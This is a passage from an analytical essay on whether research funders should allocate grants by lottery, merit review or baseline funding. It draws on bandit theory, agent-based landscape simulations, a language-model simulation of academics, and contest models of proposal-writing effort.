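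So the lottery does better than biased merit selection but worse than corrected merit selection. To make the correction, the funder must know the bias is there. If unfamiliar proposals really are worth 4, as the reviewers thought, the "correction" brings in 40, while the draw brings in 45. In this example the draw is a hedge, because its return falls halfway between those of the two kinds of merit selection whether or not the reviewers are biased. Reserving five grants for unfamiliar work would hedge just as well.

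Unequal reliability causes a different problem. *How much do you believe your results* describes 1,000 treatments tested in accurate trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and another 1,000 tested in poor trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The two groups are equally good, but nearly all the top results come from the poor trials because their larger errors produce more extreme results. The right response is to discount results from the accurate trials by half and those from the poor trials by nine-tenths.

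The ten treatments with the highest raw results have an average true value of about 0.8, and the ten with the highest discounted results average about 1.9. Ten drawn by lot would average 0. Choosing by raw results therefore still does better than a lottery here, even though it picks almost entirely from the wrong group.

If nobody can tell which trials were accurate, a treatment with a higher result can have a lower expected value than one with a lower result. Under the essay's assumptions, a treatment with a result of 2 has an expected value of 0.60, while one with a result of 4 has 0.53, because accurate trials produce a 4 so rarely that it probably came from an inaccurate one. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which the same pattern appears in careers. The most successful people in the model tend to come from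 settings where success makes further success more likely, and there early luck can outweigh merit. A funder that picks the most celebrated applicants may therefore get weaker ones than it would by picking from the level just below.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that over repeated rounds of selection, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even in a simple model where performance is skill plus luck. This can happen when luck is occasionally enormous and persists from one round to the next, because the last survivors are then mostly those who were very lucky.

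A draw can beat picking the top score for this reason alone, but the known examples are delicate. Suppose one of a hundred proposals is worth 0.1 and the rest are worth nothing, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the good proposal and 1.1 for the others. The good proposal then gets the top score only about 0.7 per cent of the time, while a draw would pick it 1 per cent of the time. The draw has this tiny advantage only because the good proposal has so many rivals with slightly noisier scores.

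The remaining case is value that changes after the award, which Avin built into his simulation. Unpredictable change that affects all proposals alike doesn't harm merit selection, because it only adds another random error. Change does harm merit selection when a high score predicts a loss. For example, a funder with ten grants might receive ten proposals on one fashionable question, each worth 8 on the day of the award, and ten on scattered questions, each worth 5. The first project to answer the fashionable question is worth 8, but any others funded on that question are then worth only 2 each. Merit selection funds all ten fashionable projects, for a total value of 26. A lottery funds about five of each kind, for a total of about 41. A funder that foresees the crowding would fund one fashionable project and nine scattered ones, for a total of 53.

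### Does it matter that the choice is random?

The gain in the five-round example comes from funding unseen projects and then using what they reveal, not from choosing them at random. If every unseen project has the same 10 per cent chance of revealing a hill, the funder could pick two in alphabetical order and still expect 380.

The amount of exploration matters much more than the method. With five unseen projects a round, the expected total rises to 478. With ten, it reaches 536, because the first round alone then has a 65 per cent chance of finding a hill. But the example favours exploration, and if the hill were somewhat lower or the chance of discovery somewhat smaller, exploring more would reduce the expected total.

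Choosing well matters too. If the funder can pick unfamiliar projects with a 20 per cent chance of discovery, funding two a round yields about 482, so good judgement about unfamiliar work is worth slightly more here than funding three extra such projects every round.

If experts are instead drawn to the wrong kind of unfamiliar project and their picks have only a 5 per cent chance, the total drops to about 306. Using experts rather than a draw could therefore add 102 to the total or take 74 from it. If these are the only two possibilities, the funder should use its experts as long as it thinks there is at least a 42 per cent chance that their judgement is good. Doubt about experts justifies a lottery only if the funder believes they are more likely to do harm than good.

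Sorzano and Pueche-Granados recommend a lottery that falls between picking the top scorers and drawing at random. Each researcher's chance of selection is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the researcher's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and *T* controls how strongly scores count. When *T* is 0.25, someone with a score of 0.9 is about five times as likely to win as someone with 0.5. A very large *T* gives everyone the same chance, while a *T* close to zero sends the money to the top scorers.

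They derive this formula by maximising the expected score minus a penalty for departing from equal chances. The penalty stands in for the value of exploration, but the calculation doesn't include learning from grants. The funder therefore still has to decide how much exploration is worth, which was the difficult part of the problem.

### Slot machines and laboratories

Mathematicians have studied the same dilemma for decades as the bandit problem. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) describes the classical version as a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Pulling a doubtful arm to learn more about it means giving up a pull on the arm that has paid best so far.

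A greedy player always pulls the arm with the best record. Suppose one arm pays 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and the player tries each once. There is a 12 per cent chance that the better arm fails and the worse arm pays. The player then stays with the worse arm forever, because its average can never fall to the better arm's average of zero. Merit selection in Avin's simulation gets stuck in a similar way.

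The simplest way for the player to escape the trap is to pull the best-looking arm most of the time and a random arm, say, one time in ten. This random exploration wastes some pulls on arms that have already proved poor. A partial lottery that sets aside a tenth of the budget for a draw among all applicants works the same way.

A more selective method is to reward uncertainty. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, sets out a standard version, known as an upper confidence bound, which gives each arm the index

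average reward so far + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of pulls on all arms and *n* the number on this arm. The player pulls the arm with the highest index. Suppose a funder has made 90 grants to a familiar line of research, half of them successful, and 10 to an unfamiliar line, 3 of them successful. The familiar line's index is 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, and the unfamiliar line's is 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26, so the next grant goes to unfamiliar work. If that work keeps succeeding only 30 per cent of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 25 more grants the funder returns to the familiar line. No draw takes place at any point.

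In 1979 John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed how to compute the optimal strategy for the classical problem. Their solution also gives each arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest index, so an optimal player does not randomise either, except perhaps to break ties.

Zhuo tested several such rules on real research. Between 2000 and 2015 the US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion on laboratories that worked out the structures of proteins. The labs ran nearly a million trials on more than 300,000 proteins, and 98 per cent of the trials failed. Zhuo found that an uncertainty bonus, combined with a preference for recent projects, described the labs' choices better than any other rule tested. Zhuo then simulated what other rules would have earned from 2005 to 2015. The table converts the results for three labs into percentages of what the uncertainty bonus earned. It leaves out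 a fourth lab whose data Zhuo considers unreliable.

| Rule | Joint Center | Midwest Center | Northeast Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus, as fitted to the lab | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy | 125 | 29 | 35 |
| Gittins index | 110 | 58 | 63 |
| Explore for a while, then commit | 128 | 57 | 54 |
| Thompson sampling | 121 | 71 | 74 |
| Greedy with perfect information | 178 | 191 | 228 |

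Thompson sampling explores at random but still uses the evidence. For each project, the lab draws a value at random from the range it still considers plausible, then backs the project with the highest draw. Among the rules that used realistic information, Thompson sampling ranked second at the Midwest and Northeast labs, behind the uncertainty bonus and far ahead of greedy choice.

At the Joint Center, the greedy rule earned a quarter more reward than the rule that best matched the lab's own behaviour, and almost as much as the best-performing rule. Zhuo's summary that the greedy rule consistently underperforms is therefore too harsh for that lab. The uncertainty bonus also had an advantage, since Zhuo had fitted its settings to each lab's records. The rewards reflect what the labs seemed to value, which may differ from what benefited science.

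A lab that already knew every project's chance of success would have little need to explore, and greedy choice would earn far more than any rule did under realistic conditions (last row of the table). Zhuo then added errors to this perfect knowledge. With the largest errors tested, the greedy rule's earnings fell to 75 at the Midwest Center and 68 at the Northeast Consortium, while the rule with an uncertainty bonus still earned 117 and 98. The main practical reason for a funder to want a rule that explores is that it is less sensitive to mistaken beliefs.

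Choosing among applicants differs from running repeated trials because each applicant usually appears only once, so the lessons are about kinds of applicant. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how a large American company chose which job applicants to interview. They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. The greedy algorithm chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired, while the exploring algorithm added a bonus for applicants whose chances were more uncertain. They estimated that the company would hire 32 per cent of the greedy algorithm's choices, 27 per cent of the exploring algorithm's and 10 per cent of the recruiters'.

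Exploration therefore did five percentage points worse than greedy choice, at least over the period of the study. But the exploring algorithm chose people the company knew little about. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3 per cent of its choices, compared with 9.4 per cent of the recruiters' and 4.2 per cent of the greedy algorithm's, although nobody had programmed it to seek diversity. A bonus for uncertainty can thus broaden a selection without a lottery. Whether the gains from a broader selection outweigh the initial loss depends on how long the organisation keeps using what it learns.

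### Lotteries against short-sighted rivals

This comparison exposes a weakness in the simulation evidence for lotteries. None of the alternatives to the lottery in Avin's simulation takes account of anything beyond each project's value on the day of the award. When a lottery outperforms them, the result shows that exploration is valuable and that the alternatives do too little of it, but not that drawing lots is a good way to explore. Sakamoto ran a harder test by comparing lotteries with baseline funding, which also spreads money widely but without a draw. He found that in many situations baseline funding combined better with peer review than a lottery did.

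Instead of using a lottery, a funder could deliberately explore Avin's map by choosing the newcomers whose projects lie furthest from anything already visible. At first, a lottery would do almost as well if the funder knows nothing else about the unseen area. So little of the map is visible at the start that a project drawn at random from the unseen area already reveals about 19 new squares out of a possible 21. Perfect spacing could add about a tenth to that. Deliberate selection becomes more useful as the map fills up, or if the funder has some clue to where the hills are.

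Defenders of lotteries can reply that real funders lack such clues. The protein labs had hundreds of measurements on each molecule and recorded the outcomes of their trials daily. A grant agency waits years for a result and may then disagree about whether the project succeeded. It also has to decide which proposals count as the same arm of the slot machine, because the bonus in the formula above depends on how many earlier grants went to the same line of research. A proposal that the agency classes as an entirely new line gets a very large bonus, while one that it assigns to an existing line gets hardly any. Avin considered a funding rule that would explicitly favour diversity but left it for future work, partly because he doubted that a real scheme could measure diversity.

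This reply is strong where reviewers know almost nothing about the unfamiliar proposals, or where their opinions are worse than guesses. It is weaker where reviewers can partly assess those proposals. Their disagreement is a rough sign of uncertainty, so even without measuring diversity, a funder could give some weight to proposals that divide the panel.

One advantage of randomness over careful selection is that it produces unbiased evidence. Zhuo had to use the record of experiments that labs chose to run to estimate what untried ones would have yielded, and warns that such a record is biased. Li and colleagues similarly lacked data on how rejected applicants would have done at interview. They could partly make up for this because the company had assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were more lenient than others. Similarly, a funder that chooses some of its unseen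 projects by lot can learn how often such projects succeed in general, and whether its experts pick better ones.

However, the comparison takes a lot of grants. To distinguish a 10 per cent chance of discovery from a 20 per cent chance by the usual statistical standards, a funder would need about 200 projects chosen by each method. A national agency could fund that many within a few years, but the funder in the five-round example makes only 50 grants in all.

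## Do the results survive when the model's assumptions change?

Avin's lottery benefited from the assumption that everyone who fails to win a grant leaves at once and is replaced by a newcomer at a random place on the map. Sakamoto relaxed this assumption and also compared the lottery with baseline funding, which pays every researcher the same small sum.

### A model with baseline funding

Sakamoto's map has 101 by 101 squares and four smooth hills, each 30 units high. Every square also has a random extra value between 0 and 1, so the ground is slightly uneven even away from the hills. Twenty researchers start at random places and share 50 units of money per round. One unit pays, on average, for investigating one square. Researchers always move to the best adjoining square, and the first visit to a square yields 90 per cent of its significance.

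The funder divides a share *p* of the money equally among the five researchers who discovered the most in the previous round. This competition stands in for merit selection, though it rewards past results and ignores proposals. The funder divides the rest equally among *N*ₙ researchers drawn by lot. When *N*ₙ is 5, each researcher has a one-in-four chance of being drawn. When *N*ₙ is 20, everyone gets an equal share of this money, so the draw becomes baseline funding.

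If *p* is 0.6, for example, the five best performers get 6 units each. The other 20 units go either to five lottery winners, who get 4 each, or to all twenty researchers, who get 1 each. A top performer can also receive some of these 20 units.

Researchers leave only after two rounds in a row in which they investigate nothing, and a newcomer then replaces them. With probability *q*, the openness of the field, the newcomer arrives from another discipline with an unrelated project and starts at a random place. Otherwise the newcomer starts on the same square as a current researcher, as a graduate might continue a supervisor's work. Avin's model corresponds to a *q* of 1.

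Sakamoto scored each policy by the share of the map's total significance that the researchers had discovered, and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. The main comparison varied *p* and *q* in steps of 0.01, for a total of about 20 million runs.

With *q* at 1, the field discovered most when the competition distributed 60 to 80 per cent of the money, and it hardly mattered whether a lottery or baseline funding distributed the rest. When the competition's share was close to zero, researchers soon found all four hills, but much of the money kept going to researchers on flat ground. When it was close to 100 per cent, they exhausted the known hills quickly and were slow to find the others. This model therefore supports Avin's case for combining merit with another way of distributing money, but that other way need not be a lottery.

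However, in a completely closed field (*q* = 0), the best policy was to hold no lottery if a lottery was the only alternative to the competition. Baseline funding did better than the lottery at every value of *p* below 1, except in the very short run. The best competitive share under baseline funding was 60 to 80 per cent at first but 20 to 40 per cent over a longer period.

Between these extremes, Sakamoto compared the best version of each policy after 50 rounds. Baseline funding was clearly ahead when fewer than about one newcomer in five came from outside (*q* below about 0.2), and the lottery was slightly ahead above that level.

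### How long an unlucky researcher lasts

In a closed field, each replacement copies the position of someone already in it. When the last researcher in some region of the map leaves, the field can lose that region for good. This resembles genetic drift, in which chance alone removes a variant from a small population. Variety therefore depends on how long researchers in unpromising places can keep working.

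α is the chance that a researcher investigates nothing in a given round. Researchers on poor ground never win the competition, so their only funding comes from the other pot, which holds 20 units when *p* is 0.6. In the model, someone with *R* units investigates *R* squares on average, and none with probability e⁻ᴿ.

Under the five-winner lottery, 15 of the 20 researchers get nothing. A winner with 4 units is idle with probability e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so α is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.018, or 0.755. Under baseline funding everyone has 1 unit, so α is e⁻¹, or 0.368.

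Now let *T* be the expected number of rounds left to a researcher who has just arrived or has just been active, and *U* the number left to one who has been idle for a single round. A second idle round ends the career, so

*U* = 1 + (1 − α)*T*

*T* = 1 + α*U* + (1 − α)*T*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *T* = (1 + α)/α², which is Sakamoto's general formula when researchers leave after two idle rounds. *T* is 1.755/0.569, or 3.1 rounds, for the lottery and 1.368/0.135, or 10.1 rounds, for baseline funding. The same formula gives the figures for other values of *p*.

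| Share of money awarded by competition | Rounds survived under a five-winner lottery | Rounds survived under baseline funding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 62.0 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 24.6 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Putting more money into the lottery barely lengthens careers, because three in four researchers still get nothing in each round, however large the prizes are. Extra baseline funding helps every researcher, which is why a closed field with baseline funding benefits in the long run from a smaller competition.

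Both policies give a researcher on poor ground the same average income, 1 unit a round when *p* is 0.6. But under baseline funding the researcher investigates about ten squares before leaving, which may be enough to cross a valley, compared with about three under the lottery, which rarely is.

Short careers have an advantage in an open field, because each researcher who leaves may be replaced by an outsider. If the 15 researchers outside the top five all depend on the second pot, about five of them leave each round under the lottery and about 1.5 under baseline funding. With *q* at 0.2, roughly one outsider enters each round under the lottery and one every three rounds under baseline funding. That inflow can make up for the careers the lottery cuts short, which is consistent with the point at which the two policies swap ranks.

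### How far to trust the comparison

Sakamoto proved, without using the map, that spreading the second pot more widely always lengthens careers on poor ground, whatever the number of researchers, the amount of money or the number of idle rounds allowed. He also tried a version in which a new hill appears whenever the remaining significance falls below a threshold. He let the field settle for 1,000 rounds and measured discoveries over the next 10,000. Baseline funding again did better at low openness, and the lottery did slightly better at higher openness. Switching from baseline funding to the lottery reduced discoveries by more than half in the worst cases and increased them by less than 15 per cent in the best. Since nobody knows how open a given field is, he recommends baseline funding as the general policy.

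Oddly, this longer test also found that a small lottery could reduce discovery. In a completely closed field where the competition distributed all the money, researchers discovered about 130 units of significance a round. When a lottery distributed 5 per cent of the money, this fell to 86. Without a lottery, the same five researchers hold all the grants forever and stay spread out, much as under Avin's *oldboys* rule. Even a small lottery lets in newcomers who start next to existing researchers, and the field begins to converge. Sakamoto rightly warns against adopting the all-competition policy, since real researchers retire.

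The advantage of baseline funding depends heavily on the model's assumption that half the money always buys half the research. If researchers instead need at least 2 units to do any work in a round, then with *p* at 0.6 a baseline payment of 1 unit buys nothing, and researchers on poor ground all leave after two rounds. Lottery winners have 4 units and can still work, so careers under the lottery last 3.1 rounds, as before. Sakamoto acknowledges that very small sums may not support any research. A theorist may need little beyond a salary, but a share of a common fund will not buy a biologist a microscope unless researchers can save or pool their money.

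The competition also favours people who already have money, because it counts total discoveries, not discoveries per unit spent. With *p* at 0.6 and baseline funding, a top performer has 7 units and a newcomer has 1. A newcomer who lands exactly on an unknown summit and investigates only that square collects 27. A top performer who investigates seven squares worth 5 each collects about 31 and keeps the grant. A lottery winner on the same summit could investigate four squares and collect about 100. This may be another reason for the lottery's small lead in open fields. The handicap is often temporary, though, because a newcomer with 1 unit investigates two or more squares in about a quarter of rounds.

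Nobody in this model judges proposals, and the funder has no vision range, so the model can't show whether reviewers overlook distant projects.

### Adding data to the map

Sakamoto and Avin assumed most of their models' settings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), sociologists tended to test their simulations of science against data, while philosophers mostly built abstract models to learn what could happen in principle. Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist, for example, designed his 1997 model to reproduce how the number of publications grows and how citations are distributed among papers.

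In *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019), the philosopher Harnagel tries to combine an epistemic landscape model with empirical data. The model includes a funder and draws on publication statistics and empirical studies of peer review. Citation counts show how unequally attention is spread across published work, and studies of reviewers show how unreliable their scores are. Both quantities matter a great deal in funding models.

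Harnagel found that a pure lottery and a partial lottery each performed about as well as perfect selection when the landscape changed over time. Similarly, Avin found that a funder with full knowledge did no better than a lottery on large maps. Because Harnagel's newer model contains real data, the agreement is some evidence that Avin's result wasn't just an accident of the model's settings.

In both models, perfect selection probably loses its lead because values change after the award. But unpredictable change acts like error in the scores, and in the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, merit selection still clearly beat a draw when the errors were three times as large as the differences in true value. Perfect selection would lose its lead only if values changed even more than that, or if so many winners crowded into the same areas that they spoiled one another's results.

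The model assumes that discoveries greatly change the value of similar projects. Citation counts and reviewers' scores can make the model's projects and reviewers more realistic, but they don't show how fast a discovery makes similar projects worthless or where it opens up new work. Citations also measure attention, which may follow fashion. Harnagel's *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* concludes only that randomness in funding may be worth exploring further through pilot studies.

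### Researchers played by a language model

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) runs a much larger simulation without the map. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small language model from 2025, plays thousands of academics over ten simulated years. Each academic has areas of expertise, a budget and a memory of past reviews and grants. The academics pick real computer science papers from the matching year, rather than writing their own, and submit them to conferences, where three simulated reviewers read the title, abstract and topic labels.

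In the experiments on research strategy, each researcher starts with 100 units of money. A project costs 10 units a year, a resubmission costs 5 and a grant brings in 20. Researchers who run out leave. *Exploiters* stay close to their earlier work, *explorers* prefer distant topics, and *cautious explorers* often move to new topics but stay near what they know.

| | Exploiters | Cautious explorers | Explorers |
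|---|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions accepted | 39.2% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Chance of at least one paper among the most cited tenth | 81% | 84% | 62% |
| Still active in year 10 | About 53% | About 53% | 41.1% |

Jin and colleagues then compared otherwise identical worlds with different mixtures of the three types. Worlds with many explorers covered a wide range of topics at first but later became less diverse because so many explorers ran out of money. Over the whole decade, worlds with many cautious explorers were the most diverse. At the end, researchers there were working on 8.5 more topics, on average, than in worlds with many exploiters. As in Sakamoto's closed field, variety depends on whether people with unusual projects can afford to continue.

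The results on unfamiliar work are harder to interpret. Reviewers accepted 48.0 per cent of the submissions closest to the author's recent papers, and the accepted papers averaged 0.95 citations within three years. For the most distant submissions, the figures were 21.8 per cent and 1.98 citations. Jin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which distant work is harder to publish but has more impact once accepted. However, multiplying the acceptance rate by the average citations gives about 0.46 citations per submission for the closest work and 0.43 for the most distant, so distant submissions earned no more citations on average than familiar ones.

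These figures also do not show that reviewers dislike novelty, because the simulation measures distance from the author's own earlier papers, and the reviewers did not know who the author was. A paper that is new to its author may be ordinary for the field. The lower acceptance rate must have some other cause, perhaps that simulated academics choose worse papers, or less suitable conferences, when they leave their own area.

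Jin and colleagues didn't test a lottery, and their simulation provides little evidence about grant peer review. They say they don't simulate the route from proposal to funding because they assume that publications go together with well-rated proposals. Elsewhere they describe a simulated funder that ranks short proposals together with the applicant's record, so it is unclear how much the proposals matter. They also included a penalty for applicants who stray from their earlier work, which would make the funder more conservative. Using this penalty would have brought the simulation closer to Avin's question, but they set it to zero in every experiment they report.

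One check was whether luck in winning a grant accumulates. Applicants just above the cutoff received about as much funding over the next three years as applicants just below it. The estimated difference was −1.5 units, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −14.5 to 11.5. One grant is worth 20 units, so the interval excludes a lasting advantage of a whole extra grant but not one of half a grant.

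*Talent versus luck*, by Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), presents a better-known model of how luck accumulates. As Scientific American's *The Role of Luck in Life Success Is Far Greater Than We Realized* describes it, the model simulates the careers of 1,000 people with different amounts of talent from age 20 to 60. Talent follows a bell curve, but success ends up extremely unequal, and the most successful people are almost never the most talented. Luck can produce this pattern if its effects multiply. If each lucky break doubles a person's capital and each setback halves it, someone with ten more breaks than setbacks ends up with 1,024 times the starting sum.

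Pluchino and colleagues conclude that rewarding past success risks giving too much to people who were merely lucky, and they compare several ways of distributing research funds. The weak point is that they treat wealth as a proxy for success, and a grant is itself a form of wealth. Someone who starts with 10 units, has neither good nor bad luck and receives 1 unit from the funder finishes 10 per cent richer without having discovered anything. This measure is bound to make policies that pay many people a little look better than they are. The model gives a good reason to be wary of funding by track record, but it has no research landscape, so it can't show which policy leads to more discoveries.

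### Size and ruggedness

Avin's large landscapes had more peaks than his small ones but were just as smooth from one square to the next, so his experiments with them don't show what happens on more rugged landscapes.

Sakamoto kept the area fixed but varied the number of hills (two, four and six) and their width (three values). Baseline funding stayed ahead of the lottery in closed fields each time. Its lead shrank as the hills became wider, because the valleys between them narrowed and researchers needed less support to cross. The number of hills made little difference.

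All of these maps are smooth, though. On the standard hill, the steepest part rises by about 4.5 units per square, while the random extra values differ by at most 1, so a researcher on a steep slope can nearly always tell which way is up. Funding of 50 units a round for 50 rounds also pays for 2,500 visits, enough to see a quarter of the map if no one visits a square twice. Under Avin's settings, researchers finish projects on only about 5 or 6 per cent of the squares in 50 years. Neither figure comes from a real field, and Sakamoto did not test how his comparison changes with the size of the map.

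Alexander and colleagues, who found the bug in Weisberg and Muldoon's program, also tested much rougher landscapes, using the NK model from biology. Each scientist accepts or rejects *N* propositions, and each proposition's contribution depends on that choice and on the choices made for *K* others. When *K* is 0, a scientist can reach the best combination by making the better choice for each proposition in turn. As *K* rises, changing one choice alters the contributions of more propositions.

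In the extreme case, a combination's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. Ten propositions give 1,024 combinations, each with ten neighbours, so on average one combination in eleven, or about 93 in all, is a local peak. A researcher who accepts only improvements will probably get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest.

In Alexander and colleagues' model, scientists could copy any change that had helped another scientist. With 96 propositions and a *K* of 8, copying cut the average search from 995 steps to 253 when the landscape was smooth, meaning that similar combinations had similar values. When the values were unrelated, a discovery gave no information about nearby combinations, and copying barely changed the average result, which was 0.68 without it and 0.70 with it. Alexander and colleagues concluded that findings from smooth landscapes don't carry over to research in general,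 because nobody knows what real landscapes look like.

They did not model funding, but the same reasoning applies to it. In the earlier example of a funder with five rounds of ten grants, a successful search raised the value of every later grant because the new hill contained many good projects. If the neighbours of a good project are no better than other projects, searching yields 42 a round, compared with 50 for known work, and the funder never recovers the difference.

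Ruggedness can hurt merit selection as well. Reviewers judge a new proposal partly by comparing it with similar work, which is a poor guide on a very rugged landscape. If reviewers know nothing else, their scores become noise, and merit selection discovers no more than a lottery that costs less. If they can somehow still see the values of nearby projects, merit selection does well. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, a researcher who picks the best of eight visible neighbouring projects gets 0.89 on average, compared with 0.5 for a newcomer at a random place. So a modeller who makes the landscape more rugged must also decide whether to change the vision range.

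Exploration pays off, then, only if the landscape is smooth enough for one good project to lead to others, and divided enough that researchers who improve step by step won't reach the best hill on their own. Sakamoto defends his fairly smooth landscape by pointing out that an innovative result usually leads to a chain of similar papers, which would not happen if small changes made an approach useless. This is reasonable evidence against extreme ruggedness, but we more easily notice the discoveries that started such chains than those that led nowhere, and some chains may grow because a topic is fashionable.

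*Better than Best*, which also uses NK landscapes, finds that a group whose members always adopt the best available solution can do worse than one whose members adopt any solution better than their own. The second group keeps a variety of approaches for longer, while the first may get stuck with a mediocre one. The model concerns what scientists copy from one another, not how funders choose. It suggests that Avin's worry about always funding the leading project doesn't depend on a landscape of smooth hills, although less strict selection may be enough to address it.

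### Does research have a map?

Every landscape model described so far gives a project a single height, which measures its value to one field. Bedessem thinks this misrepresents research, because a project's interest lies in its connections with other work. He borrows the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea of a "system of practice", in which each scientific activity has an immediate purpose and also serves wider ones. For example, someone lights a match to light a Bunsen burner, uses the burner in an experiment, and runs the experiment as part of a search for a new treatment.

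One activity can also serve several systems at once. Bedessem imagines researchers who develop a technique for purifying the proteins involved in a virus's replication so that they can stop it. Cell biologists may want the same technique, and so may bacteriologists looking for a vaccine against a resistant bacterium. A map of antiviral research would show only part of the technique's value.

Bedessem uses this point against both Avin and the argument that many proposals are equally good, so the funder may as well draw lots among them. He replies that two proposals that seem equal in isolation may differ in their connections. Reviewers from a single field may miss these connections too, so he extends his criticism to ordinary peer review. He would prefer to spread decisions among more evaluators.

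A modeller could answer by adding dimensions to the map, but this would have two opposing effects. Each project would have more neighbours, 80 in four dimensions compared with 8 on a flat grid, but the unexplored space would grow faster. On a grid 101 squares wide, the squares within two steps of a project make up about 0.25 per cent of the grid in two dimensions and about 0.0006 per cent in four. More connections might help reviewers recognise a distant proposal, but far more proposals would be distant.

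This criticism doesn't apply to Sakamoto's calculation of how long researchers survive, because the calculation doesn't involve a map. But it shows only that baseline funding keeps more people at work, and whether they find anything still depends on what there is to find.

A better reply from defenders of lotteries is that connections reveal what a project would be worth if it succeeded, but not whether it will succeed. Bacteriologists can confirm that they need a way to purify certain proteins without knowing whether a particular technique will work. Suppose three fields would each gain 10 units if the technique worked. Everyone can then agree that success is worth 30, but the proposal's expected value is 3 if its chance of success is 10 per cent and 12 if the chance is 40 per cent.

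## How does the way money is awarded change what researchers propose?

In the landscape models, researchers propose projects by a fixed rule. In Avin's model, they propose the best adjoining square whether a panel or a lottery awards the money. Real applicants know how the funder chooses, and they can respond by working harder on the application, picking a different question, or not applying at all. The funding rule therefore affects which projects are proposed as well as which are funded.

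### Effort spent on winning

Economists use the word contest for any situation in which people spend something costly for a chance at a prize. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, apply the idea to grants. Each researcher has an idea of value *v*, meaning the amount of science the project would produce. The funder can't see *v*. It sees only the strength *x* of the written proposal, and it funds the strongest ones. Writing uses up time for research, and a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea than about a poor one. The researcher picks the *x* that maximises

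(*v*₀ + *v*) η(*x*) − (1 − *k*) *c*(*v*, *x*)

Here η(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, and *v*₀ is any private reward from holding a grant, such as promotion or prestige. The term *c*(*v*, *x*) is the research that the applicant gives up to write the proposal. She gets back a share *k* of it because writing sharpens her ideas, and Gross and Bergstrom call the rest waste.

In their main example, ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, with low values the most common, *c* is *x*²/*v*, and *k* is one-third. They chose these settings for illustration, without data. Suppose that nobody cares about prestige and that reviewers rank proposals perfectly. If the funder supports 15 researchers in 100, the winning ideas are worth at least 0.71. A researcher whose idea falls just below that minimum would give up as much as 0.71 units of research for a certain grant, so the winners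 must write proposals so strong that matching them isn't worth it to her. If only one researcher in 100 wins, the minimum rises to 0.93, and the winner has to give up nearly as much research as the grant is worth to keep such close rivals out.

The model's formulas give these results per grant:

| Scheme, for 100 researchers | Average value of a funded project | Waste | Gain to science |
|---|---|---|---|
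| Fund the best 45 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Fund the best 15 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Fund the best 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Draw 15 from the best 45 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In the partial lottery, a place in the draw is worth a third of a grant, so each of the 45 qualifiers puts a third as much work into her proposal as she would for a guaranteed grant. Altogether, the researchers lose 5.7 units of research to writing proposals, compared with 9.4 when they compete directly for the 15 grants. The funded projects are worth less in total, 10.0 instead of 12.1, but the net gain to science rises from 2.7 to 4.2. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the gain per grant in a partial lottery depends only on how many applicants qualify, not on how many of them win.

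Prestige makes the competition more wasteful. If holding a grant brings a private reward of 0.25, the competition for 15 grants wastes 0.85 per grant, more than the 0.81 that the projects are worth. The partial lottery still yields a net gain of 0.09. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste a little. When reviewers struggle to tell strong proposals apart, extra polish improves an applicant's chances less, so the best applicants stop polishing sooner.

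In the example without prestige, researchers with ideas worth more than about 0.79 do better in the competition than in the lottery, because they are certain to win the competition. They make up about half of the competition's winners. If they took their ideas to another funder, the lottery would lose some of its advantage. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that the way money is awarded could change who applies, which their model leaves out.

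The example also contains no bad ideas. A draw among all 100 researchers, with no proposals, would gain 0.50 per grant and beat every scheme in the table, because the average idea is worth that much and nobody spends time writing. If the pool also included the cranks Polanyi worried about, with one worthless idea for every genuine one, the draw would gain only 0.25. The partial lottery would still gain 0.28, because people with worthless ideas would not put in the work to qualify.

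Two changes to grant applications fit the model's account of applicants' effort. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on their proposals. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) replaced their twice-yearly competition with a yearly one in two stages, partly to reduce applicants' work, but the total work hardly fell. Applicants' effort seems to have depended more on the prize and the odds of winning it than on the application format. Neither change involved a lottery, and Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing peer review with lotteries, although researchers have since asked applicants to New Zealand's lottery how long they spent preparing their applications.

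### Effort that improves the project

The contest model assumes that the value of each idea is fixed before anyone starts to write. If preparing a proposal improves the project, a rule that reduces this effort also reduces the quality of the science. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a chapter that surveys economic models of grant-making, discusses both models in which preparation improves the project and models in which it does not.

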